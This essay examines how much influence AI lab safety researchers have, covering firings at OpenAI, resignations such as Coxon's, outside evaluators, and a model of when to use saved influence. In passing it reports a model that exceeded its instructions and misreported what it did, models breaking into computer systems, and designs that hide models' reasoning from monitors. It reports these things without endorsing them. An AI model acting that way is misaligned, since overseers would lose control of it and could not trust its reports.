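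NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* reports that OpenAI's own researchers flagged bad behaviour in a model during testing shortly before its launch, and the company cancelled the launch. At first sight, this is what the researcher with the dangerous model wanted and didn't get. Cancelling also had a downside for OpenAI. Jain said that the model was less prone than earlier ones to give up when a task became hard, and the company announced the cancellation a day before its annual developer conference, where a new model would have been welcome.

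The timing makes it hard to give the staff all the credit. Only months before, executives had told employees that tests must not hold up a release. Since then, the company had disclosed the Hugging Face breach, another model had reached an Australian health database, and Altman had publicly supported slower AI development. A second embarrassing failure would have hurt OpenAI much more in September than in the spring. The two requests also differed because the employees in the spring were worried about a gap in monitoring, while the testers in September had measured bad behaviour.

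OpenAI also had a commercial reason to hold the model back. It had built GPT-6.1 Astra to do complicated jobs with little supervision, and paying customers can't safely give such jobs to a model that exceeds its instructions and then misreports what it did. Customers also still had the previous Astra model to use.

The most plausible explanation is that executives needed the testers to find the problem, but took it as seriously as they did because of the year's scandals and the nature of the defect. The researcher in the example has less leverage than the Astra testers. A model that helps attackers break into networks may work well for every honest customer, so she can't rely on the sales department to want the delay.

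### A pledge that Anthropic withdrew

A written commitment can give staff leverage that doesn't depend on scandal, but only while the commitment is in force. Anthropic's staff could cite the company's pledge to pause under certain conditions, but the company dropped that pledge in February 2026.

If Buck Shlegeris is right that many people at Anthropic would push for reasonable safeguards, Anthropic should be the lab where worried employees can most easily hold the company to its promises. Yet Anthropic dropped a rule that could have stopped it while others carried on. That doesn't prove that executives overruled these employees, since some safety staff may have thought that a pause by one company would only let less careful competitors get ahead. Competition also gave Anthropic a commercial reason to drop the rule.

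It is impossible to say who won without knowing how the staff divided. But management can rewrite its own commitments, and OpenAI's promise of compute to the Superalignment team proved no more durable. A pledge is most useful to staff when breaking it would embarrass the lab, and a lab can reduce that embarrassment by changing the pledge before it has to keep it.

### An executive who opposed a launch

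Seniority may not make an objection more effective. In January 2026 OpenAI fired a top safety executive who had opposed its plan to let ChatGPT produce erotica. The company said she had discriminated against a male colleague on the basis of sex, which she called "absolutely false", according to KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week*, which summarises a *Wall Street Journal* report.

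The order of events is weak evidence that the objection caused the firing. Safety executives object to launches as part of their job, so if a company fires one for any reason, it will probably be after she has opposed something. The allegation might be true or a pretext, and settling that would take evidence about the colleague's complaint that the company hasn't published. The company still planned to release the product when the story came out in February, so her rank had not been enough to stop something it expected people to want.

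### Three researchers and the models' reasoning

More is known about Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, the safety researchers whom OpenAI fired on 1 October 2026. For months they had used their expertise, good reputation and access to senior people inside the company. *The Wall Street Journal* reconstructed the dispute in an article that Hindustan Times reprinted as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*.

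Reasoning models, which OpenAI introduced in late 2024, write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Safety staff can read these steps to check whether a model is planning something it shouldn't. In 2025, before they joined OpenAI, Balesni and Korbak led a paper arguing that companies should preserve this "rare glimpse" into how AI systems make decisions. Wang was a co-author, along with leaders from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta.

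A company could destroy this advantage by building models that reason for longer while writing less down. Such models might be more capable, so a lab that refused to build them could fall behind. In the summer of 2026, Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid this change. Balesni posted a link to it in an internal OpenAI channel that included Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist. By August, Balesni and several colleagues had written a similar proposal, under which companies would agree not to pursue designs that hide the scratchpad from people. Balesni said he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive. OpenAI also authorised him to speak with Greenblatt about it, and he then sent Greenblatt a version without company secrets.

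Korbak was meanwhile working with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. OpenAI had brought METR in to investigate the Hugging Face incident. Mia Glaese, the vice president of research and safety, wanted to keep outside groups from seeing OpenAI's intellectual property. Korbak argued internally that METR would get too little access. OpenAI allowed a limited inquiry and made Korbak its main technical contact. METR hired Greenblatt as a contractor to help read the records, and Korbak exchanged messages with him on OpenAI's internal system and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

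On 1 September, the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's new Astra model used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. Pachocki called the report "confused", but worried about an industry race towards models that nobody could monitor. OpenAI began looking for the source. Its security team called in the three researchers, among others, and asked the three to unlock their personal phones. The investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker, Balesni said, and found that some of the researchers had set their chats with him to delete automatically. A week later OpenAI called the three to separate meetings at the same hour and fired them.

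### What each side says about the firings

Korbak said OpenAI told him he had lost its trust because of how he communicated with METR. In a post quoted by The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that nobody gave him details or put anything in writing, and that talking to METR was his job. Balesni said the company told him he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations and implied that he had leaked its secrets.

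OpenAI gave Wang a different reason, saying she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email. By her account, she had asked the company to remove this access nearly a year earlier. She opened a sensitive message by mistake in September, did not share its contents and reported it immediately. An OpenAI spokeswoman told the *Journal* that the company had no problem with the access itself.

All three deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside OpenAI, and Greenblatt denies being the source of any such leak to The Information. They made their case in an open letter to board members and OpenAI's safety committees on 8 October. They wrote that they had dealt with outsiders "in coordination and discussion with board members and the C-suite", according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*. They asked OpenAI to keep its promise to let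 outside auditors work inside the company, to keep models' reasoning open to monitoring, and to let safety researchers talk openly with the rest of their field.

OpenAI's research leaders replied the next day in a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. They wrote that the three had violated "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the investigation had found a significant breach of trust "beyond what's outlined in the letter", but they did not say what the breach was. They said the company had never fired anyone for raising concerns and was very forgiving of mistakes made in good faith. OpenAI later told the *Journal* that it had not approved Signal for work, but that using it wasn't the only reason for the firings.

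The disappearing messages gave OpenAI reasonable grounds for suspicion, since a leaker would want messages to vanish. But Korbak was right that security-minded people use the setting routinely, and the deleted messages might have cleared the researchers. The company's reluctance to give reasons is easier to criticise. It could have told each researcher privately, in writing, which information they had mishandled, but the researchers say it never did.

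Aschenbrenner had also pressed the company on safety before he was dismissed in 2024 over an alleged leak to outside researchers. These dismissals could mean that OpenAI uses its confidentiality rules to get rid of critics. They could also mean that safety researchers break such rules more often than most employees, because much of their field works at nonprofits and they have more reason to talk to outsiders. Balesni himself said he partly hoped that the explanation was a badly run investigation by tired and paranoid people, according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*.

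California's whistleblower law might cover parts of Balesni's internal campaign. It probably wouldn't have protected Korbak's conversations with METR, even if OpenAI fired him over them, because METR is neither a manager nor an authority.

The three had some effect while they were there. METR's report on the Hugging Face incident, which Korbak helped it produce, gave the public far more detail than it would otherwise have had. But the breach was already public when OpenAI's leaders agreed to an outside investigation, and Korbak failed to get METR all the access he wanted. OpenAI also said it agreed with the letter that an industry-wide commitment on models' reasoning was needed, "including from OpenAI". That statement commits OpenAI to nothing until the companies write down what they will refuse to build. They have a commercial advantage at stake, and customers are unlikely to complain about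 losing a scratchpad.

Their reputations helped them more after the firings than before. The 20 House Democrats named all three in their letter and asked Altman to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information. They also asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why OpenAI considered it grounds for dismissal. This attention may make the company more careful next time, but it may not comfort people who still work there. Korbak said that former colleagues had told him they were afraid to talk to outside groups or raise safety concerns. He isn't a neutral witness, but three sudden dismissals without a public explanation could frighten employees even if they don't believe OpenAI retaliated, because they can't be sure how to avoid being fired for the same thing.

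### What outside evaluators may hear from staff

Independent evaluators working inside a lab could give safety staff considerably more leverage. Executives can tell the public that an employee's fears are exaggerated, but they would find it harder to dismiss the same concerns from an independent team that had seen the same evidence. How much this helps depends on what the evaluators are allowed to see and whom they are allowed to talk to.

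| Arrangement | What evaluators can use | Contact with staff |
|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI, July to August 2026 | Internal code and documents; one escorted researcher from each group, on OpenAI's devices | Some technical staff |
| METR at Anthropic, announced October 2026 | "Employee-like" access to offices, hardware, tools and systems | Employees should share information, except on subjects such as model designs |
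| Apollo Research at OpenAI, announced November 2026 | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records; a team of six for four months | Staff whom OpenAI has approved in advance |

Labs have a real reason to limit external evaluators, because they fear that evaluators could take secrets to competitors, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. In the summer pilot, METR and Redwood gave OpenAI a 61-page report and published only a broad summary. OpenAI could remove sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators couldn't independently disclose what it had removed.

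In September Altman promised evaluators "employee-like access". On 16 November OpenAI signed up Apollo, METR, Goodfire and Transluce, four outside organisations that study AI models, and announced the programme in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, said that only two of them seemed able to talk to employees and none could read the company's internal messages (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that it expected to deepen these arrangements, for which the industry had no standards yet. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of partners but thought the terms fell short of Altman's promise.

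The fired researchers had asked for such a programme, but they probably didn't cause it. Altman made his promise weeks before their letter, after Anthropic had made a similar promise, and OpenAI said on 9 October that it was already finalising the contracts. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* says that OpenAI admitted political pressure had forced it to act, but the sentence it quotes says only that the assessments support commitments the company made in an accord with the White House. Even so, three publicised firings and a letter from Congress would have made it awkward for the company to abandon the idea.

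Apollo has negotiated some useful protections. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information from its reports, but not to drop a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, but it can say when OpenAI has declined to confirm something.

Suppose the researcher with the dangerous model worked at OpenAI and wanted to show Apollo where the safeguards fail. If OpenAI had already put her on its list of approved staff, she could suggest which tests to run, and Apollo could publish the results of its own tests without quoting her. If she wasn't on the list and approached Apollo herself, Apollo would have to tell OpenAI before discussing anything substantive with her. OpenAI says evaluators can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list, but by the time she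 had that conversation, her managers would already know she wanted it.

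## How much staff gain by leaving

A researcher who has resigned can talk to evaluators, reporters or senators without being on her lab's list of approved staff. She can also choose her next job, which may do more for safety than anything she says when she leaves. But she can't control how many people listen to her. Many people who leave a lab reach no audience outside it, while Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, counts 6.1 million views for the post in which Jan Leike explained why he was leaving OpenAI, and more than 100 million for Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026.

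### Where the 2024 leavers went

Leike joined Anthropic the same month he resigned from OpenAI, and continued his alignment research. He had complained that OpenAI kept his team short of compute, and people with rare skills can sometimes solve that problem by changing employers. He also kept his access to frontier models. But he still works for a company competing to build them, so someone like Holly Elmore, who wants safety staff to quit the labs altogether, probably wouldn't count him as having left.

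Daniel Kokotajlo mostly gained the freedom to publish. He founded the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that publishes the kind of forecasts he used to make for OpenAI. In April 2025 he and his co-authors published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research. In one ending the AI race continues and the AIs wipe out humanity, and in the other the leading American lab slows down in time. As an employee, Kokotajlo would probably have needed OpenAI's consent to publish anything like this. Vice President JD Vance said in May that he had read *AI 2027*, but it is much harder to tell whether any official has changed a policy because of it.

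William Saunders left OpenAI in February 2024 and testified to a US Senate subcommittee that September. He said that for long periods, weaknesses in the company's security would have let him or hundreds of other engineers steal its most advanced models. Leopold Aschenbrenner had raised similar worries with OpenAI's board while he worked there, and says this contributed to his firing. Because Saunders had already left, he could tell senators his concerns on the record without risking his job. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced his AI whistleblower bill eight months after the testimony. Testimony like Saunders's may have helped build support for the bill, but it has not become law.

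### Three other departures in 2026

Mrinank Sharma's letter on leaving Anthropic in February got about a million views and 5,000 reposts in 48 hours, by Lichtenberg's count. As head of Safeguards Research, he could presumably have discussed the company's safeguards, but he wrote that he hoped to study poetry and practise "courageous speech", and a footnote cited a book on a philosophy called CosmoErotic Humanism, according to Futurism's *Doom and Gloom*. Later that month, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, and readers couldn't tell from the letter whether Sharma objected.

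Zoë Hitzig's resignation essay, published in *The New York Times* the same week, criticized something much more specific, OpenAI's advertising strategy. Readers could understand the complaint without knowing how models work, and the company could have addressed it by changing its plans. There is no public sign that it did so because of her, but people can at least check later whether a complaint this specific worked.

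Alex Turner left Google DeepMind over the company's Pentagon contract. His account names the executives he approached and describes what they told him. The account didn't undo the contract, but it gives outsiders a rare record of a failed attempt at quiet influence. He could hardly have published it while he was still making that attempt.

### What Jacob Coxon said

Coxon worked on pretraining rather than safety. Pretraining is the first stage of building a model, in which it learns from huge amounts of text, images and code. Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic* describes him as a 27-year-old British mathematician who joined OpenAI in 2023 through a residency for people new to AI. A former colleague called him a "normal researcher" with the usual worries. A friend once tried to persuade him to leave pretraining because it could be dangerous for the world, but he stayed.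 He assumed that governments would coordinate a slowdown if one were ever needed.

He moved to Anthropic earlier in 2026 because of its reputation for safety and found its efforts sincere, according to Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* ("Anthropic researcher leaves over fears of 'uncontrollable' AI"), which retells his interview with *The Wall Street Journal*. But he came to believe that no company could responsibly build AI that outperforms people at a wide range of tasks without government intervention or a coordinated slowdown. Hindustan Times reports that he made up his mind alone, then asked friends and people in the AI safety community for advice.

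Coxon announced his resignation on X on Tuesday, 8 September. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, dates the post to Monday, but the Associated Press and several other outlets say Tuesday. RMF24's *„Igrają z naszym życiem”. Matematyk bije na alarm ws. sztucznej inteligencji* ("'They are gambling with our lives': a mathematician sounds the alarm over artificial intelligence") puts his announcement on the same day as OpenAI's announcement of a mathematical breakthrough, and Nolan dates OpenAI's press briefing on the breakthrough to Tuesday. Some copies of the post are dated 9 September, probably because it was already Wednesday in Europe.

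He began the thread by accusing both of his employers of acting irresponsibly, "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". In its most quoted passage, he wrote that the people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that executives who chose sensible phrases for the press expressed fear in private.

He criticised the two companies for different reasons. He thought many people at OpenAI had not absorbed what was at stake for civilisation. People at Anthropic, in his view, understood the risks well but believed that nobody else would act responsibly, so they had to get there first. In a Turkish translation of the thread in Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi* ("A blood-curdling AI confession"), he calls this an arrogant gamble that nobody should launch from a private company's Slack.

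He was more hopeful about American labs agreeing on a pace, because warnings such as the Hugging Face attack had made a deal more feasible. But he didn't think the world was on track to avoid a global race, and avoiding one might require something as costly as a temporary ban on improving models. He finished by asking researchers at the labs whether they wanted to start training a superintelligent model without rigorously understanding its mind. He urged them to consider using the moment to demand different conditions, which they could do without resigning. He himself was leaving the industry, according to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026).

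In an interview with Mills the next day, Coxon said he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to stay ahead of its competitors, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested*. He worried that pressure to move fast would make teams cut corners or skip steps in their oversight. These remarks weaken the accusation in his first post if readers took it to mean that Anthropic was already being careless. They fit better with the rest of the thread, in which taking part in the race is irresponsible however carefully a company does it.

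Supporters and critics called Coxon a whistleblower. He rejected the word because he had revealed no company secrets and was only repeating in public what researchers said to each other. Neither company commented immediately. The Associated Press noted that Anthropic had recently promised to "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, later said he agreed with Coxon more than he disagreed.

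The Associated Press also wrote that the posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. Other outlets, including Mills, give that figure as views, and one person can account for several views. The number of readers was therefore probably smaller, though still enormous for a man with hardly any online presence.

### The colleagues who agreed with him

Within about a day, two people who still worked at Anthropic had backed Coxon under their own names. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, wrote that Coxon was correct and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade. He thought Anthropic was trying its best, but said it had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to have one.

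Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's Cognitive Oversight team, said he was speaking for himself, not the company. According to Nolan, he wrote that more senior employees tended to be more concerned, and that companies kept building AI systems because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. He said researchers had no reliable way to align these systems, only methods that could nudge them towards better behaviour.

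Lichtenberg also cites a third Anthropic researcher, Joe Benton, who called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". But Hindustan Times reports that Benton had moved to METR in late August. Benton and Coxon were on the same British team at the International Mathematical Olympiad as teenagers.

These replies helped because Coxon's main claim was about what people at the labs believed. A pretraining researcher knows what his colleagues say, even if he has no special authority on how likely AI is to kill everyone. His colleagues can confirm or deny his account, and Hubinger and Marks confirmed it. They didn't endorse everything else in the thread, and by staying in their jobs they disagreed with Coxon about what to do next.

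The belief was already known. Nolan points to a 2022 survey by the research group AI Impacts, in which the typical machine-learning researcher gave a 5% chance that AI advances would cause human extinction or something similarly severe. The figure rose to 10% when the question was about people losing control of advanced AI. A legislator could have known this for four years and still assumed that the people in charge of safety at the best-regarded lab would have said something if they agreed.

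### Seven departures compared

| Who left, and when | Role | How specific the charge was | Known personal cost | Reach | Traceable effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| William Saunders, OpenAI, February 2024 | Research engineer | Specific: weak protection against theft of models | Not public | Senate hearing | No law |
| Daniel Kokotajlo, OpenAI, April 2024 | Forecaster of AI progress | General: loss of trust in the leaders | Risked about $1.7 million in equity, but OpenAI let him keep it | National press; a scenario read by the vice president | Helped draw attention to OpenAI's exit papers, which the company changed |
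| Jan Leike, OpenAI, May 2024 | Head of alignment | Fairly specific: too little compute, safety behind products | Leadership of his team | 6.1 million views | A new post at Anthropic; no known gain in compute at OpenAI |
| Mrinank Sharma, Anthropic, February 2026 | Head of Safeguards Research | Vague | Not public | About 1 million views in two days | None known |
| Zoë Hitzig, OpenAI, February 2026 | Researcher | Specific: the advertising strategy | Not public | *New York Times* essay | None known |
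| Alex Turner, Google DeepMind, 2026 | Researcher | Specific: the Pentagon contract | Not public | Public essay; city council testimony | None on the contract |
| Jacob Coxon, Anthropic, September 2026 | Pretraining researcher | General: both labs are racing | All his Anthropic equity | More than 100 million views | Public agreement from serving colleagues; a quicker political response |

The clearest change in the table, to OpenAI's exit papers, followed the publication of documents. Coxon had no documents and made a broad charge, yet he reached far more people than the leavers who complained about particular contracts, chips or products. A broad charge is easier for strangers to repeat. It is also harder for a company to address, since Anthropic couldn't have ended the race between labs.

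The cost column leaves out influence and covers money because little else is public. Coxon gave up a lot of money but little influence at Anthropic, where he had worked for four months and was one of many researchers with similar skills. Leike gave up the leadership of a team that OpenAI disbanded as soon as he left. The researcher who found that a model's safeguards fail falls between them. She doesn't run a team, but she may be the only person who will test the next model as hard.

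### The response in Washington and at the labs

Within about 48 hours of the post, Republican senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell". In Britain, a former Treasury minister called for a treaty on superintelligence and a Labour MP proposed a ban on developing "out-of-control" models. Senator Bernie Sanders said he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence.

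He and Representative Greg Casar unveiled it on 23 September. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, sets out its terms:

- It would permanently ban any system that exceeds human cognitive ability, or that is capable enough to plan and carry out humanity's destruction or disempowerment.
- Work on the most advanced AI would pause until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules.
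- After that, companies would need federal approval to deploy such systems.
- Some violations would carry up to 20 years in prison.

Some current lab employees endorsed the bill under their own names, including Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a researcher in OpenAI's Safety Systems group, and Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind who said he wasn't speaking for the company. Few safety staff had publicly backed anything so drastic before. Even so, Cappelletti thought the bill was unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress that had struggled to agree on much milder rules.

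Amodei published his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September, four days after Coxon's post. He proposed putting outside evaluators inside the labs, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and seeking cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed on its own to bringing in outside evaluators. Sam Altman agreed that the industry had to pace the frontier and promised to match that commitment. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, also backed Amodei.

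President Trump said that a "strong and smart" president was the only guardrail the country needed. China dismissed the American executives' warnings as fearmongering. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, admired Coxon's courage but thought predictions of armageddon were irresponsible.

On 5 October Coxon, Kokotajlo and Turner testified to the New York City Council. They had worked at different labs and left for different reasons, so an official who hears them together will find it harder to dismiss each as one unhappy employee. But the fines the council was considering would matter little to companies worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

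### How much of this Coxon caused

The dates suggest that the global reckoning over AI began before Coxon's post, although Hindustan Times writes that it "all started with a guy nobody had ever heard of". OpenAI and Anthropic had both disclosed over the summer that their models had broken into real computer systems, and had paused some of their testing. More than 1,300 lab employees, including Amodei, had signed the "Pacing the Frontier" statement. On the Sunday before Coxon's post, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called on his blog for a coordinated slowdown and government intervention, according to RMF24.

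Sanders's bill can't have originated with Coxon either. Sanders and Casar had said the week before that they would soon introduce it, as Common Dreams reported at the time.

It is harder to tell whether Coxon's departure prompted Amodei's essay. Amodei had already stood apart from the rest of the industry by asking for mandatory government vetting of the most advanced systems before release, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). METR and Redwood Research had spent part of the summer inside OpenAI, so outside evaluators weren't a new idea. He could have written much the same essay if Coxon had stayed. But his own head of alignment science had just said publicly that the company had no plan for superintelligence, so he needed to say something soon. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, reportedly as early as mid-October and at a valuation of up to about $2 trillion,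 and it would not have wanted investors to hear only from Coxon and Hubinger.

Coxon most likely brought the essay forward, gave it a much larger audience, and made it easier for Altman to agree quickly. He probably had less effect on what it proposed. It also seems likely that he prompted the reaction from Cruz, who was commenting within two days, and that his post gave Hubinger and Marks an occasion to speak. These are real gains for a researcher four months into the job. But if he had posted the same words in May, before the break-ins and the staff statement, they might have had no more effect than Sharma's.

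### Laws and lab decisions by December

Congress does not appear to have passed any law restricting frontier AI in the three months after Coxon resigned. The Sanders–Casar bill and the bills from Grassley and Lori Trahan all remained proposals. Lau and colleagues report that members of both parties launched an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus in the House in November. It has more than two dozen members, who plan to work on legislation and advise Congress when an AI system malfunctions or is compromised.

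The law that did pass, which Trump signed on 3 December, was mostly an overhaul of federal permits for energy and infrastructure. His administration says it will enable the construction of more data centres, which may help the labs get more computing power. Regulators will require new data centres to have plans to pay for the extra electricity they need or to generate their own, according to Associated Press' *Trump signs bill to speed up permitting for energy projects*. Washington therefore responded to voters who worried about their bills, but not to people who worried about superintelligence.

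The November elections may matter more than anything Congress did in the autumn. Democrats won majorities in both chambers, and more than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice of candidate. The new majorities take office in January with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, enough to hold hearings and issue subpoenas but well short of the two-thirds needed to override a president's veto.

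Of the changes at the labs, the autumn agreements with outside evaluators are the most likely to have resulted from September's events, though OpenAI linked its own to an accord with the White House. The behaviour of OpenAI's own models was a more direct cause of its training pause and its decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra. Concern about safety did not stop the company from working on stronger models. Nolan reports that, on the day of Coxon's post, OpenAI told journalists that in late August it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than Astra.

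### Why this resignation travelled further

Leike's 2024 post differs from Coxon's more than Lichtenberg's phrase "nearly identical" suggests. Leike said that OpenAI was putting products ahead of safety culture, which most readers saw as a dispute about how the company was run. Coxon told readers that the people building AI thought it might kill them and their families. He also named Anthropic, which had largely escaped this kind of criticism because it presents itself as the careful lab.

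Lichtenberg puts more weight on the audience. When Geoffrey Hinton left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about the danger, ChatGPT was five months old and most people were simply amazed by it. By September 2026, 64% of Americans in a Reuters/Ipsos poll disagreed that building data centres rapidly was a good thing, and 77% were worried about electricity prices. Polls suggest that opinion turned in February and March, so Sharma resigned as it was changing. People with these concerns were ready to believe bad things about AI companies, even if they weren't worried about extinction, and politicians facing an election had reason to respond to them.

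A network of researchers at AI safety nonprofits also helped Coxon by quickly spreading his statements. Supporters of faster development took this as evidence of a coordinated plot to win regulations that would favour the biggest companies, and pointed out that some of the nonprofits' funders have links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Coxon says he decided to leave before he asked anyone for advice. Even a sincere resignation can be publicised in an organised way, which makes the number of views weaker evidence of spontaneous alarm. The post also spread well beyond that network. The investor Bill Ackman called it worrying, and the broadcaster Krystal Ball shared it too, according to TRT Haber's *Yapay zeka şirketi Anthropic araştırmacısı Coxon'un istifası yankı uyandırdı* ("The resignation of Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic,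 caused a stir").

The equity he gave up can't explain the post's first surge, because he didn't disclose it until Wednesday, after the post had been spreading all night. Giving it up was a costly signal that makes his sincerity easier to believe, which may have helped him later, when sceptics were looking for a motive.

Some of the attention was probably luck. Lichtenberg describes what Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade, in which a claim seems more plausible each time people hear it, so more of them repeat it. A cascade can start because a few large accounts happened to share a post at the right time. It can spread a false warning as easily as a true one, so nobody can tell from 100 million views whether Coxon is right.

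### Departures that nobody noticed

Staff who consider leaving will probably think of Coxon, because he is so well known. Far fewer people have heard of Tom Cunningham, an economics researcher who quit OpenAI. Futurism reports that before he left, he sent an internal message accusing the company of turning his team into a propaganda arm and discouraging research on AI's harms. His accusation was specific, and he had seen the work himself. Benton's move to METR also got little attention until Coxon resigned two weeks later.

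The effect on a researcher's expectations can be large. The three posts with known view counts, Coxon's, Leike's and Sharma's, average about 36 million views. If ten other people left over safety in the same years and reached no one, the average for all thirteen would be about 8 million, nearly all of it from Coxon's post, and the typical person who left would have had no audience. Ten is a hypothetical number, but not an extravagant one. By Kokotajlo's estimate, OpenAI alone had lost more than ten AGI safety staff by August 2024, and outsiders could name only some of them.

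Those departures can still be useful despite their small audiences. Benton can now evaluate models from outside, and Cunningham's message may have given his colleagues something to think about. Such effects can also take years to appear. Coxon told his interviewer that he took note when Kokotajlo and others left OpenAI's safety team in 2024, but he kept training models for two more years. A count of the effects of Kokotajlo's resignation made at the time would have left him out.

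## When to use saved influence

If Jacob Coxon had resigned in 2024 instead of 2026, far fewer people would probably have listened to him. The delay helped him by accident, because he was not saving his influence. An employee who deliberately saves hers is seeking the same benefit, but she may misjudge the timing or never act.

### A simple model of waiting

Suppose the researcher with the dangerous model can spend all her influence on fighting this launch, or save it for a decisive moment T years from now. Count whatever she would achieve by acting now as 1. On average, waiting achieves more if

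(1 − d)^T × r × u × g > 1

The letters stand for four things she has to guess:

- d is the chance each year that she loses her position, because the lab fires or moves her or because she burns out.
- r is the chance that she recognises the decisive moment in time.
- u is the chance that she then acts.
- g is how many times more an intervention achieves at that moment than it would now.

The numbers in this illustration are invented. Say the moment is two years away, d is 0.3, r is 0.5 and u is 0.6. She has a 49% chance of still being there, and about a 15% chance of being there, seeing the moment and acting on it. Waiting is then better only if g is more than about 6.8. If d is 0.1, r is 0.8 and u is 0.9, her chance of doing all three is about 58%, and g only has to exceed about 1.7. Two colleagues who agree about how dangerous the models are can still give her opposite advice if one has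 more faith in what she will do later.

She would also do some ordinary work while she waited. Suppose each year of it achieves 0.2 on the same scale, and that she would lose her job if she fought the launch. In the pessimistic case, she is certain to do the first year's work and has a 70% chance of doing the second year's, which adds 0.34 to the value of waiting. The g she needs falls from 6.8 to about 4.5, and in the optimistic case from 1.7 to about 1.1. But she should count only what she adds beyond what she could do elsewhere. Holly Elmore would probably say that such work at a lab does net harm. If each year of it counts as −0.2, the g she needs in the pessimistic case rises to 9.1.

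The comparison so far assumes that speaking now uses up all her influence, which is roughly true of resigning but not of writing a memo. Suppose she objects to this launch, keeps her job, and has a share k of her influence left for later. Objecting now is worth 1 plus k times the left-hand side of the formula, so waiting is better only if the left-hand side exceeds 1/(1 − k). If she keeps half her influence, both thresholds double, to about 13.6 and 3.4. Her ordinary work doesn't affect the comparison, since she does it either way. If objecting increases her influence, as tempered radicals hope small wins will, she never gains by waiting. The argument for saving influence is therefore a much stronger reason to delay a resignation than to delay a quiet meeting.

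### The effectiveness trap

Most people who plan to speak at the decisive moment probably believe their u is close to 1. *How Could Vietnam Happen?* (Thomson, 1968) gives reasons to doubt it. Thomson worked on East Asia policy at the State Department and the White House from 1961 to 1966, as limited American involvement in Vietnam grew into a full-scale war. He was teaching history at Harvard by the time he published the essay, according to the Overseas Press Club, which gave it an award.

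Thomson tried to explain why officials who doubted the war had said so little. He thought an official's most valuable asset was "effectiveness", a mixture of training, style and connections, and that nothing colleagues did could harm him more than whispering that he was losing it. Officials protected their effectiveness by giving way on the current issue so that they could be effective on a later one. Thomson called this the effectiveness trap. It kept people inside the government from arguing as clearly or as often as they might have, and from resigning in protest.

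Even some of the most senior officials, whose wealth and reputations were secure, stayed silent to keep their connection with power. A researcher who expects to be braver once she is a team leader with vested shares may therefore be wrong. She can lower d by never annoying anyone, but that habit may also lower u, so the employees most likely to remain until the decisive moment may be the least likely to use their influence when it comes.

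Officials who did speak had a different problem, which Thomson called the domestication of dissenters. When Undersecretary of State George Ball began to express doubts, his colleagues encouraged him to become the in-house devil's advocate. They periodically asked him to make his case and then escalated the war. Thomson assumed Ball felt good because he had fought for what was right, and the others felt good because they had given him a full hearing. President Johnson is said to have greeted another doubter, Bill Moyers, as "Mr. Stop-the-Bombing". Thomson admitted he had enjoyed being his boss's "favorite dove".

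The same could happen to a safety researcher who gives her honest opinion at every launch, as research on consistent minorities seems to support doing. Executives may come to treat hearing her objection as a routine step before they launch. She can test for this by asking when her objection last changed anything. But a dissenter who rarely wins may still be useful. Thomson accepted that matters might have got worse faster if Ball had kept quiet or left earlier.

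The White House also gave its doubters the job of calming critics, because they were good at it. One colleague of Thomson's, who had worked on Indochina since 1954, spent three-quarters of his time on public relations for the war. Thomson had to prepare a pamphlet called *Why Vietnam*, and tried and failed to add a question mark to the title. A lab might also ask its most worried researcher to write the safety section of a launch announcement. If that becomes her main job, her ordinary work could easily do more harm than good.

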